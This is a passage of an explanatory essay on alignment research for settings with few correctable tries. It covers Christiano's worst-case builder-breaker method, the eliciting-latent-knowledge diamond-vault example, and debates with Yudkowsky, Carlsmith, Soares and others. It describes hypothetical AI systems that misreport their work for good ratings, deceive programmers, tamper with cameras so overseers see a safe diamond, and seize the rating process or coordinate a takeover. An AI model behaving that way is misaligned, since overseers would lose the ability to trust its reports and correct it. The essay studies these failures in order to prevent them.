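# Alignment research designed to work with few or no correctable tries

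## Why some alignment research assumes there may be no second try

AI alignment is research on how to build artificial intelligence systems that try to do what people want. Paul Christiano, who ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave roughly that definition in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. Because the definition concerns what a system tries to do, a system that misunderstands a request may still be aligned, while one that understands the request but works towards something else is misaligned, even if its output looks useful.

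Alignment researchers, like most engineers, usually build something and see where it goes wrong. Suppose a company deploys an AI system and rates its work once a week. The system learns to earn good ratings by misreporting what happened that week. The staff notice some days later and stop the misreporting by retraining the system so that its rating also drops if they regret the week's work a month later. In the interview, Christiano used a similar hypothetical case as an example of the many faults that people will be able to train away.

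The staff gained *empirical feedback*, which is what researchers learn by building or running real systems and seeing what happens. The deployment was also a *correctable try*, meaning an attempt to build an aligned system after which people can still notice a failure, fix it and try again. Empirical feedback and correctable tries usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. If the system had locked the staff out of the company's servers, they would have learned a great deal but had no way to use it.

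Some researchers look for methods that should work even if powerful AI systems allow few correctable tries, or none. Their work falls into three main families. Christiano and ARC began a programme of worst-case alignment, which looks for training methods for which there is no plausible story of failure. Agent foundations is mathematical work on what reasoning, goals and correction mean for an idealised agent that is part of the world it acts in. Provable or guaranteed safety pairs an AI system with a formal model of the world and a checkable proof of safety, or at least a bound on the chance of harm.

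### What a second try is worth

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 20%, that chance is about 67% for five tries and 89% for ten. A team with ten tries at 20% each is therefore more likely to succeed than a team with one try at 80%.

That calculation assumes that every failure is correctable. If each failed try has a 10% chance of preventing any further tries, ten tries give about a 69% chance of success. If each failure has a 50% chance of doing so, ten tries give about a 33% chance of success, and adding more barely helps.

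The simple formula also assumes that tries are independent, which real tries are not. A team that finds out why its first system failed should do better with its second, so the formula is too pessimistic for that team. But successive tries also share methods, and a flaw in a shared method can make all of them fail. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no method of the current kind can work, and that if such methods can work, each try has a 40% chance of success. One try still succeeds 20% of the time, but ten tries now have just under a 50% chance of producing at least one success, and further tries cannot raise that chance above 50%.

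Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, describes a concrete version of this. Many alignment researchers are trying to adjust training so that models generalise well, and he calls these bets "very correlated with one another". Very capable models may turn out to do whatever training is most likely to reinforce, however developers arrange the details, in which case every one of these bets fails. (He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%.)

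The weekly ratings example shows another way for tries to depend on each other. The retrained system still aims at a good rating; its developers have only made it look further ahead. In the interview with Filan, Christiano worried that developers could keep fixing faults this way, each time lengthening the period over which they judged the system. The remaining faults would always be ones that took longer, or involved more elaborate deception, than any seen so far. Eventually, taking control of the rating process might become the surest way for many systems with the same aim to get a good rating, and they might all do it at about the same time. A long run of successful patches would be poor evidence about whether this would happen, since none of them had changed what the systems aimed for. Christiano added that developers might find it hard to tell whether they had fixed the underlying problem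 or only patched it, and harder still to justify holding back while competitors went ahead.

### The first critical try

The argument that the most important try at alignment will not be correctable is usually associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He writes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system at a level of intelligence where an unaligned system would kill everyone. His examples are a system able to design molecular machinery and pay a stranger over the internet to mix the ingredients, and a system able to break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Yudkowsky grants that people can learn "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, but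 argues that they cannot learn from an error that has killed them.

Yudkowsky does not claim that alignment is impossible. He thinks people would work out which of their ideas were any good if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. If researchers had a textbook from a century in the future, with all the simple methods that really work, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the situation to the history of the activation function, a small component of neural networks. For the field's first decades, most networks used the sigmoid, a fragile function that passes training signals badly through many layers. Researchers eventually replaced it with max(x, 0), which is simpler and works much better. He expects people to make the first critical try at alignment with methods that are fragile like the sigmoid, before they have found the simple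 ones that work.

Yudkowsky also expects a deadline. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He thinks humanity would be under threat by historical standards even if it had unlimited safe retries before a deadline, or unlimited time but only one try.

The argument depends on how much the lessons from weaker systems carry over to the dangerous one, and the MIRI essay gives several reasons to expect little. Developers cannot train a system by letting it do lethal things and then correcting it, so they must train it where failure is safe and hope it stays aligned where failure would be lethal. A smarter system has options that a weaker one lacked, and a fault that developers suppressed earlier may return. Some faults cannot show up early because a system has no reason to consider overpowering its makers until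 it could succeed. Yudkowsky expects that training against a toy version of that choice would produce local fixes that fail in a much smarter system. He also expects many safeguards to fail together after a sharp gain in ability. He compares this to humans, who went in a short time from farming to contraception and stopped serving the reproductive "goal" evolution had selected them for.

Yudkowsky supposes that deliberate deception of the programmers is about the median alignment problem of superintelligence in order of appearance, and infers that around half of these problems will first arise after it. The estimate of one half only restates his supposition, which he offers as a guess made in ignorance, so it should carry no more weight than a guess.

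Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that alignment has to be right on the first critical try, but denies that researchers can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. This seems a little unfair to the MIRI essay, given what Yudkowsky grants about weaker systems. The two do disagree about how much carries over from those systems. Christiano sees no sudden leap from safe to dangerous intelligence in any foreseeable way of building AI, because developers will keep training as ability gradually rises. He thinks researchers can study deception in advance. If they solve it, they can then study the problems hidden behind it, and if they don't, those problems won't affect the outcome.

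He concedes that failures may not settle disputes about alignment until it is too late, because companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. People usually settle hard technical disputes by watching things fail, but for some of the highest-level questions, he writes, they will have to be "unusually reliant on careful reasoning rather than empirical feedback loops".

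*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) argues that a critical first try is not always a reason to worry. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to whether the water is poisoned, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. People have also succeeded at hard things on the first attempt, such as landing on the moon, after working in lower-stakes settings that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. Carlsmith takes the core of the concern to be that AI may not allow this kind of practice, for instance because AI systems may actively work against attempts to find out their motives. That claim is narrower than "there is only one try" and more useful to debate. Researchers can test it in part by checking whether a fix made on one model still works on a stronger one, although such checks only cover the increases in ability that developers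 have already made.

Carlsmith also asks whether a first critical try has to happen. He ties it to the moment when AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to disempower all humans if it tried. He thinks people might prevent any single system from gaining this advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. He is less hopeful about groups of systems. If people come to rely on some AI systems to restrain others, the systems might be able to take over by coordinating. They might also be able to do so without coordinating if a war or one visible revolt gave many of them the same reason to seize power within a short time. This is the same danger of correlated failure as in the weekly ratings, but at the scale of a society.

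### Reasons that do not depend on a single try

A researcher could reject Yudkowsky's argument and still choose to do theoretical work. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) justifies such work without assuming that retries will be unavailable. Christiano calls an AI system *egregiously misaligned* if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for avoiding this depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change with scale. Christiano wants a method that works however those facts turn out. In a comment under the essay, he compares the problem to a malicious file that, once unzipped, records a user's keystrokes and sends them to a stranger. Programmers should be able to prevent that by writing the unzipping software properly, whatever the facts about compression.

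Christiano's other reasons are practical. It is often easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to find out how the algorithm behaves in practice, so a researcher who looks for such stories can propose and check methods much faster than one who builds each system. The researcher can also use simple or extreme cases, since the method has to work in those too. And because Christiano does not know what future AI will look like or how soon it will come, he prefers methods that he has already checked against a wide range of possibilities. Working on paper gives him more tries, because a proposal that fails there harms nobody. He estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy for which nobody could think of a plausible failure story.

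Christiano was not forecasting that trial and error would be scarce. He wanted theoretical and applied work to run in parallel, and guessed that applied work would eventually outweigh theory by orders of magnitude even if the theory succeeded. He gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work would matter. He wrote in the comments that more of his optimism relative to Yudkowsky came from expecting that "winging it" would work for long enough for early AI systems to completely change the situation. The following year, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he said that his research focused on cases where almost every factor goes wrong, while much of the chance of survival lay in easier worlds.

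Advocates of provable safety borrow their standard from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where a single failure is unacceptable and engineers must show in advance, by analysis, that the risk is small enough. The standard makes sense even if retries are possible, since a country can build another reactor after a meltdown, but no regulator treats the first meltdown as a test. However, nuclear engineers can calculate the odds of an accident partly because they know from long experience how often pumps and valves fail, and a similar calculation for an AI system needs another source for its numbers.

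Strong evidence that fixes carry over from weak models to much stronger ones would remove most of Yudkowsky's reason for avoiding trial and error. It would weaken Christiano's case only somewhat, since researchers could still find failure stories quickly, and it would not affect the engineering standard.

These researchers need some other way to discover that an idea is wrong. Researchers on worst-case alignment look for counterexamples on paper. Agent foundations researchers rely mostly on theorems about idealised agents, and guaranteed safety researchers rely on proofs, or proven bounds, about a system acting in a model of the world. ARC has since added numerical tests that compare its predictions of a network's behaviour with the results of running the network on random inputs. Other groups train language models to hide or misstate what they know, then check whether a method can recover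 it. These experiments come closest to ordinary trial and error, and Yudkowsky's doubt about whether lessons carry over applies directly to them.

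## Testing proposals by counterexample: the eliciting latent knowledge report

Christiano looks for flaws in an idea on paper, using a method that works like a two-player game. The *builder* proposes a way to train an AI system, and the *breaker* describes a situation in which that training would go badly wrong. In *My research methodology*, Christiano plays both sides, alternating between thinking up an algorithm and thinking up a story about how it fails. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the players and applied the method to the single problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including things that people cannot check. Researchers usually call this problem ELK.

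### How a round works

The builder starts from what Christiano calls an unaligned benchmark, the system that a developer would train if nobody worried about alignment. The builder's method has to produce a system about as capable with only a little more computation, because developers will be tempted to skip a method that needs much more. Researchers call the extra computation the *alignment tax*. A breaker can defeat a proposal with a story in which the system is egregiously misaligned or the tax is too high.

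In the ELK report, a round begins when the builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker replies with a test case, which describes how the model and the people training it might reason. The builder describes the good model that training should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad model that the same training might produce instead. The builder can then ask for more detail, point out contradictions in the scenario, or argue that training would find the good model. If the builder wins this argument, the breaker needs a new counterexample; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

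The breaker's story can be very unlikely. Christiano wrote in a comment under his essay that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", and he tests it by adding detail. In one of his stories, people rate predicted videos of the future, and the system picks a plan that secretly gains control of the cameras. He adds detail by supposing that the system changes configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, then sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The story fails if its details contradict each other or anything known about the world. Nobody can specify a neural network one parameter at a time, so at some point he has to judge that someone could fill in the rest.

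Christiano allows stories about models that reason far more simply than any real network, such as one that predicts the future by simulating physics. He rules out stories that depend on the model being too weak, for example unable to use human language, because he does not think alignment methods need to handle such models.

When every algorithm the builder can think of fails, Christiano goes back to the failure stories and works out their implications to see whether any of them is inconsistent. He may also add an assumption about the world that seems to make alignment possible, and throw out the stories that violate it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that AI systems working for people can gain resources and keep their options open about as well as AI systems with other aims. Each such assumption weakens the result, because a method that relies on it protects people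 only if it is true. Christiano wants researchers to state these assumptions openly and explain why a failure would be acceptable if they were false.

The game can end in two ways. The builder may arrive at a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story, and researchers should then implement it and see how it behaves. At that point Christiano expects, at best, convincing arguments and a few years of failed attempts to break the algorithm, not a proof of safety. Or the breaker may combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment could be impossible. Christiano counts this as a kind of victory too, because it would show which extra facts about the world any working method has to rely on.

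### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an automated vault that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the vault, which has a camera and many sensors and mechanical devices that can work together in ways too complicated for the owners to follow. The system includes a *predictor*, a neural network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The owners rate predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure looks for the actions whose predicted video would get the best rating.

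The owners only rate videos, so a plan gets a good rating if the video shows a diamond, whether or not a diamond is there. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond to the camera lens. The owners see a diamond and approve, so training pushes the system towards letting thieves do this. A capable system might also find such a plan with no thief involved.

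The owners could install more cameras, perhaps with some watching the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it. It may stop working once the system's plans are sophisticated enough, and they want to avoid a situation in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

Christiano and colleagues suggest asking the system instead, in a proposal they call the baseline. If the predictor correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show, it must represent the tampering in some form. So the owners add a second output to the network, called the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The owners train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering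 is clumsy and obvious. They hope the reporter will keep answering honestly in cases they cannot follow.

The breaker attacks the baseline by supposing that the predictor and the owners both reason with Bayes nets. A *Bayes net* is a set of variables with links showing which depend on which. Someone who knows the values of some variables can use it to work out the probabilities of the others. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. An owner's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

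The owners want a reporter that finds the points the diamond occupies, checks which of their categories those points fall into, and answers accordingly. Christiano and colleagues call this the *direct translator*. The breaker describes a different reporter, the *human simulator*, which ignores everything in the predictor's net except the actions and the video. It works out what a person who saw them would believe and gives that answer.

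| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond in the vault? | Human simulator: is the diamond in the vault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | A hand, then a crooked photograph | No | No |
| A thief swaps the diamond for a fake that no person could detect | A diamond | No | Yes |

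The owners can label only cases like the first three, so the training data contains only such cases. Training adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so both have zero loss, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish between them. Training might still produce the direct translator, but that would depend on facts about neural networks that Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on.

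Labelling mistakes make this worse. If a trick fools the owners into mislabelling even one case, the human simulator repeats the mistake and still has zero loss, while the direct translator is penalised for giving the true answer. Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside, partly because they think people could make errors rare enough that none would appear in the training set. All their later rounds assume perfect labels, which favours the builder.

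### What the breaker has to show

For a counterexample to count, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The undetectable fake meets all three conditions. A model that can predict how people talk about diamonds and rooms understands the question. Its answer is unambiguously wrong because the diamond is gone. It knows this because it represented the swap, which is how it predicted the video correctly.

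Christiano and colleagues consider only plain questions with plain answers, and call this the narrow version of ELK. This rules out counterexamples such as replacing the atoms of the diamond one by one over many years, because it is unclear whether the result is still the same diamond. They think the narrow version may be enough for safety. If AI systems can keep people alive and well while people work out harder questions for themselves, then people mostly need true answers about mundane things, such as whether anyone has tampered with the cameras.

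The report acknowledges that it has no formal definition of knowledge and that human judgement settles each case. In the comments under ARC's announcement, one reader pressed ARC on what "unambiguous" meant. ARC replied that it felt much more comfortable judging counterexamples with informal definitions than trying to write down an exact one, since every proposal so far had failed in cases that nobody would dispute. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, worried about assuming that people are competent judges of whatever matters until something goes wrong. A powerful search might look for situations where the human concept of "the same diamond" breaks down. ARC's reply works only as long as proposals keep failing in clear cases. If a builder found a proposal whose only failures were unclear, the players would have no agreed way to decide who had won.

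### Better labels

One way to improve the baseline is to get correct labels for cases that would fool an observer. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result, since the operator knows what happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. The observer checks for 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the same wrong answer and is penalized in training.

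The breaker replies with a more thorough simulator that does the best reasoning it can with human concepts and so checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter fails only on tampering that the predictor has missed, and the direct translator fails in those cases too, so both have the same loss. Later, the vault system finds an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows, and the thorough simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

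The builder could try to teach people about transistors by having AI assistants help the operator learn as much as possible about the world before planning an attack on the vault. Christiano and colleagues assume, in the builder's favor, that existing ideas for training such assistants work and that the assistants honestly describe what they find. One of these ideas is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

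The breaker can still win, because understanding something may take more computation than predicting it. Networks learn through gradient descent, making many small adjustments that reduce the loss, and science done by people and assistants might not reach the same knowledge with as little computation. Christiano and colleagues compare training a model to predict how proteins fold with training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If explanation takes much more computation, the assistants would fall behind the vault system unless their developers accepted a large alignment tax. A reporter could then get a loss of zero by simulating the best-informed person that the computation budget allows, and it would miss any attack that this person could not understand. The builder could answer by proving that people can learn anything that gradient descent can, but Christiano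 and colleagues do not see how to prove this.

Another proposal uses gradient descent to improve people's model of the world directly. The builder searches for the change to that model that would let people predict the videos best. People then adopt the change and label the data with the improved model. Christiano had already suggested a method of this kind, called imitative generalisation. If it works, people end up with the best model that can be found with the available resources, so a simulator of some less informed person would do worse on the labelled data.

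The breaker answers that the best model may not include concepts like diamonds or robbers, and may instead describe the world in entirely unfamiliar terms. People who adopted such a model could predict every pixel of the video and still not know whether the diamond was in the vault, so they could label only the video. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching the AI's concepts to human ones *ontology identification*. They think physics gives the clearest examples of a mismatch, such as an AI that describes the world as atoms where people see solid objects, but they worry more about messy models that do not divide the world into anything a person would recognise as a concept.

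Eliciting Latent Knowledge does not treat this as final. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the code. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules in that code, but people who could watch it run might find themselves in it within a few years, and the right match might then seem obvious. A builder would need to explain how people could recognise the right match in any model they were given, and the report has no such explanation. That leaves the original problem of how people can learn from a model that predicts well whether the diamond is there.

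### Penalties on the wrong reporter

If the two reporters behave identically in training, the builder can try to favour the direct translator by some other feature, usually by adding a penalty to the training loss. Since both reporters have a loss of zero, training then favours the one with the smaller penalty.

A penalty on complexity can favour the direct translator when the predictor's concepts are close to ours, but it can favour the human simulator when they are far away. The human simulator needs an entire model of how a person thinks, so its size, h, depends only on the human model and stays the same however large the predictor becomes. The direct translator only needs to know where a few human concepts sit in the predictor's net, but its size, t, grows as the predictor's concepts move further from ours. For example, counting the people in a room is easy to translate if the predictor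 represents solid bodies, harder if it represents molecules, and harder still if it represents atoms or fields. As an illustration, suppose h is 10 million parameters. If t is 1 million for a predictor that represents solid bodies, the penalty favours the direct translator. If t is 50 million for a predictor that represents fields, the penalty favours the human simulator by 40 million parameters, and making the penalty stronger only increases that advantage.

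Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is unrealistic and that it cannot be extended forever because the physical world is only finitely complex. They expect other kinds of mismatch to have the same effect, and note that the inner workings of existing networks already look complicated enough to make translation difficult.

The builder might instead penalise computation time. The human simulator has to reason through a whole human model to answer a question, whereas the direct translator can look the answer up. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, for example, the translator might have to look at many of them. This is a complete counterexample only if the human simulator's computation stays fixed as the predictor grows, and it might not. Reasoning well with human concepts can be extremely hard, and the direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor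 has already done. The breaker has to argue that the training cases are not hard enough for this to matter. An encrypted message, for instance, would be equally unreadable to both reporters. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample much weaker than the earlier ones and left open whether someone could design a set of training cases in which honest answers take less computation.

A more elaborate penalty applies to reporters that answer only after the predictor has finished. The predictor computes that a robber has taken the diamond before it computes everything the camera will later show. Suppose the robber puts up a fake screen, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip in view of the camera.

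The counterexample reverses the order of events. A robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then decides whether to steal it. After the tampering, the owners are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether it will be. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that the owners will think so can now answer before the honest reporter, and it will say that the diamond is safe whatever the robber decides.

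The builder can also test whether the reporter depends on the predictor. Astral Codex Ten compares this to hiring someone to translate Chinese and secretly giving them a recording in Klingon. If they translate it as fluently as everything else, they have been making up their translations. The human simulator only needs to find the actions and the video inside the predictor, so it would work with many different predictors, while the direct translator would produce gibberish with most of them. The builder therefore adds a penalty for the number of predictors a reporter works with.

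To beat this penalty, the breaker imagines a reporter that has memorised what the right predictor looks like, outputs nonsense if it finds anything different, and simulates a person otherwise. Memorising the predictor is easy only if the predictor is simple to describe. The breaker therefore needs a predictor that is simple to describe but has a huge number of variables, since otherwise one of the earlier penalties might work. A simulation of physics could meet both conditions, because a few laws govern every atom. But a good predictor also has to know which starting arrangements of atoms are likely, which includes everything it knows about human psychology, and that is not simple. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this added complexity would rescue the proposal but did not consider the matter settled.

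In their last round, the builder compares the reporter's answers across many inputs. If the reporter mentions tampering in a situation where it is obvious but not in a nearly identical one, the owners should suspect that it is telling them what they would believe anyway. A bad reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across situations that it cannot see, which might take more computation than answering truthfully. The breaker replies that a bad reporter could learn to pass whatever checks people can apply, and that the computation needed may depend only on the human model. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight".

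The breaker won every round, but the wins became narrower. A simple story about a hidden theft defeated the baseline. To defeat the later penalties, the breaker needed predictors with very particular properties, or had to argue that a form of cheating with a lower penalty probably exists. The authors first thought the core of the problem was finding any training objective that prefers the direct translator. By the end they thought several of their penalties could do this in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure there was a single fundamental difficulty.

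### When the breaker's story falls apart

A breaker can also lose because a story turns out to be impossible. Christiano's example concerns imitative generalisation, in which people adopt the model that predicts best. He imagined an AI that learns an atom-by-atom simulation of the world and an easy way to read the camera's data off the simulated atoms. Any model that lets people predict the video would have to include all the facts about atoms. Adding a statement about how atoms make up diamonds would lengthen the model without improving its predictions, so the search would leave it out. People would then have a model that predicted the video perfectly but gave them no information about the diamond.

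When Christiano looked at the details, he found that this could not happen. The computer running the simulation is itself part of the world it has to simulate, and no computer can simulate itself and its surroundings in full detail. He soon replaced the story with one in which the AI uses rough, high-level reasoning for some parts of the world but still relies on concepts that are lower-level than ours, or just alien to us. He thought something like this could happen, so he went back to looking for a better algorithm.

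One commenter found a possible gap in the story. People would surely notice that their new model gave them no information about the things they care about, and could have the AI look for another one. That would stop them from trusting a useless model. But the builder would need a way to find a better model at a similar cost, so the original proposal would still fail on competitiveness.

Two readers played a round of the game in the comments under ARC's announcement. One proposed a way to measure the distance between a state in the AI's model and a state in the human model. Roughly, two states are close if no series of actions would lead to noticeably different observations. The owners could then judge an unfamiliar state by the familiar ones closest to it. The second reader, playing breaker, imagined that the AI had connected the camera and the vault's controls to a box that simulates what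 a person would expect to see. This state would be at distance zero from one in which the diamond is safe. The builder answered that the AI would have little incentive to take such a complicated route, and that doing so would expose it to real threats that the box did not simulate. The breaker replied that tampering takes about the same effort however ambitious the task, while doing the task honestly gets harder as the task grows, so tampering eventually becomes easier. Neither conceded, but each came away with a more precise idea of what the other had to show.

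### Is a story enough to abandon an idea?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, liked the general approach but asked how Christiano could tell when a failure story was compelling enough to justify looking for a new algorithm. His example was iterated amplification, which Christiano had worked on for years. In this method, a person gets help from AI assistants that answer smaller parts of a question, and the combined answers train a stronger assistant. As Shah recalled, people had objected around 2016 that such a system could not learn to translate a language if nobody involved spoke it. Christiano later gave what looked to Shah like a more general version of the same objection as a reason for trying something else.

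Christiano answered that he had a low bar for plausibility and had always been able to tell a failure story about amplification. In 2016 he had thought that the learning might happen inside the system of assistants, and as late as mid-2017 he thought that something like amplification might work without big changes. By early 2018 he had decided that it needed more fundamental additions. He had spent much of that time on applied work, and it took him a while to understand what a safe system would have to do. He gave up the idea gradually, as he came to believe that no small repair would prevent the failure, so the story alone did not decide the matter. Another researcher might have given up the idea earlier or kept working on it.

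Shah also doubted the method more generally, because a breaker can always say that training does not fully control what a model learns, so the model may do something terrible in a situation that nobody considered. This objection applies to every proposal, so it does not help anyone choose between them. Christiano said that he starts from a trivial story like this and makes it more specific by asking what kind of model training would produce, why it would do well in training, and why it would later decide to kill people. If some other model would do even better in training, the story fails. Shah accepted this but thought that it required a good deal of intuition, and did not believe that he could apply the method himself. The reliance on intuition limits how far other researchers can check the results, since two careful breakers may disagree about when a story is specific enough.

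In the same discussion, Shah compared builder-breaker to a technique that computer scientists use to write programs automatically. The software starts with a candidate program and searches for an input on which it fails. It adds this input to a list, finds a new program that works for everything on the list, and repeats, aiming for a program that works on every input. In alignment, the program corresponds to a training method and the input to a possible world. A single counterexample is useful in both cases because every later proposal has to handle it too. If the software can search all the inputs and finds no failure, the program is correct, but a person who runs out of failure stories may have missed some. Another commenter similarly objected that ruling out every plausible story would require understanding how the algorithm behaves, which is the hard work that the method was supposed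 to avoid. Christiano replied that fast iteration would help until researchers had an algorithm that was hard to break, and that they were a long way from that.

### The comparison with early cryptography

Theorists in computer science also design algorithms for the worst case, but their worst case is usually something they can specify completely, such as a network of points and lines on which an algorithm runs slowly. Christiano acknowledged that no one can specify a story about the world that completely. He thought early cryptography was a closer parallel. Its founders told informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret, and the field only gradually turned these into exact definitions, such as semantic security (roughly, that an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents).

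Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, asked why this comparison did not make Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had made Dai. Attackers have broken systems with security proofs because the proofs' definitions or assumptions left something out. Dai also asked whether Christiano would want something like a security proof before letting a system become superintelligent.

Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe attacks that a security proof does not cover, but that system builders often do not care enough to address them. He guessed that someone had already pointed out a material weakness in the proofs behind SSH, a common protocol for logging in to remote computers. He also thought that alignment might differ from cryptography because developers are trying to avoid creating an adversary. He would want proofs of key properties where possible, deliberate attempts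 to break the system, and experiments under pessimistic conditions before anyone used an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic.

If Christiano is right about why secure systems fail, a determined breaker should find most holes before anyone is harmed, and the danger is that developers ignore them. If Dai's pessimism is justified, some holes escape even experts who are looking for them. Christiano said he might become more pessimistic if he went through real cases in which an analysis had failed in subtle and surprising ways. Other researchers could go through such cases too.

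### Unrealistic models and sudden jumps

Real neural networks do not reason with tidy Bayes nets, but Christiano and colleagues argue that the breaker's simple counterexamples still matter, because a strategy that works for real, messy networks should also work for one that happens to reason simply. Christiano adds that he has not seen any alignment method that works *because* a model is complicated. A larger, messier model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but less likely to be understandable in every part. A method that handles the simple cases may still fail on real ones, and Christiano and colleagues expected that moving to messier cases would eventually require experiments.

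In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris warned that people assume the worst for several different reasons and often confuse them. A researcher who does so because simple cases are quicker to analyse should not later treat the result as a forecast. The breaker's stories are easy to misread as forecasts, but they show that a strategy *could* produce a human simulator without estimating how often it would.

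Nate Soares of MIRI raised a different objection, which Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. Like Yudkowsky, he expects a sharp gain in ability, which he calls a sharp left turn. The system's new abilities might not come from gradient descent, so further training might not correct them. Its concepts might also change too fast for the reporter to interpret. A reporter that kept up would need to be a very capable system itself, and someone would have to keep it honest. Soares concluded that the ELK plan assumes away the hard part of the problem.

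Soares acts as the breaker here by proposing a test case in which a model keeps learning by means its developers did not build. Christiano and colleagues had considered models that do their own learning, and treated them as a second difficulty alongside ontology identification. They had only a rough hope of handling it by solving ELK again for whatever learning process had appeared inside the model. They did not know whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK, so even a complete answer to the rounds above might leave most of the problem unsolved.

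### A contest or a shared map?

Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher, argues in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the game is more useful when the players cooperate. Both want a plan that avoids catastrophe. The builder tries not to overlook plans that would work, and the breaker tries not to accept plans that would fail. A good breaker looks for counterexamples that rule out many similar plans at once. If the breaker can find only small technical objections, that suggests the plan is worth stating more exactly.

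Demski also thinks the players can drop the worst-case rule. A builder may argue that a plan will probably work, provided that the builder states which unlikely events the argument ignores. Suppose an argument assumes that at least one of ten coin flips will come up heads. The breaker can object that the chance of ten tails is about one in a thousand, which may be too high when failure means extinction. With billions of coins, the chance of all tails would be too small to matter.

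Alex Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, complained that the game pushes researchers to condition repeatedly on speculative dangers until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". His example is a network that has already learned from human data and then gets a reward for approaching diamonds. A breaker points out that it might come to care about the reward process instead. Turner thought that players too often conclude from this that simple reinforcement learning cannot work. He wanted them to ask under what conditions the network would learn to care about diamonds, and then run experiments. He was willing to believe that his own hopeful story about the network was wrong, but he did not want anyone to discard the approach while learning more still took little effort.

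Demski answered that the rules already allow the builder to make this reply and to test any assumption the breaker uncovers. He said that players who treat every counterexample as decisive and never return to an idea they have dropped are playing badly. Turner partly conceded, saying he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, not the ideal version or Demski's own practice. He agreed that his main point was that experiments can settle some of the uncertainty. Demski admitted to a bias against such experiments, because he did not see how to confidently apply their results to much more capable systems. They still disagreed about whether a very large network would already contain parts that model its own training, which the reward could then strengthen.

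The ELK rounds give Turner's charge some support. The penalty on reporters that work with many predictors failed against a counterexample in which the predictor was both enormous and simple to describe. Yet Christiano and colleagues wrote that the penalty seems promising in the apparently typical case, where the reporter is much simpler than the predictor. Someone who had to train a reporter now should probably use it despite the counterexample. Christiano and colleagues seem to agree, since they say that a best guess at a practical approach would use many of the ideas in their report. Researchers can use the worst-case rule to decide where to look for something better, but it is a poor guide to which of the broken methods to use in the meantime.

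Demski recommends playing the game on the whole alignment problem for a while before choosing one part to work on. He says players who do this find that their arguments keep depending on the same vague words, such as "agent", "optimisation", "values" and "beliefs", and that they cannot judge a plan properly until someone defines those words more precisely. He sees this as the link between Christiano's style of research and MIRI's, which tries to define such words mathematically before proposing how to build anything.

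## Theorems about idealised agents: agent foundations

Once agent foundations researchers have defined a word such as "agent" mathematically, they try to prove theorems about anything that meets the definition. The field takes its name from a research agenda that MIRI published in December 2014 with six supporting papers. MIRI gave the agenda its present title in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, according to a later note in MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

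### Why the definitions come first

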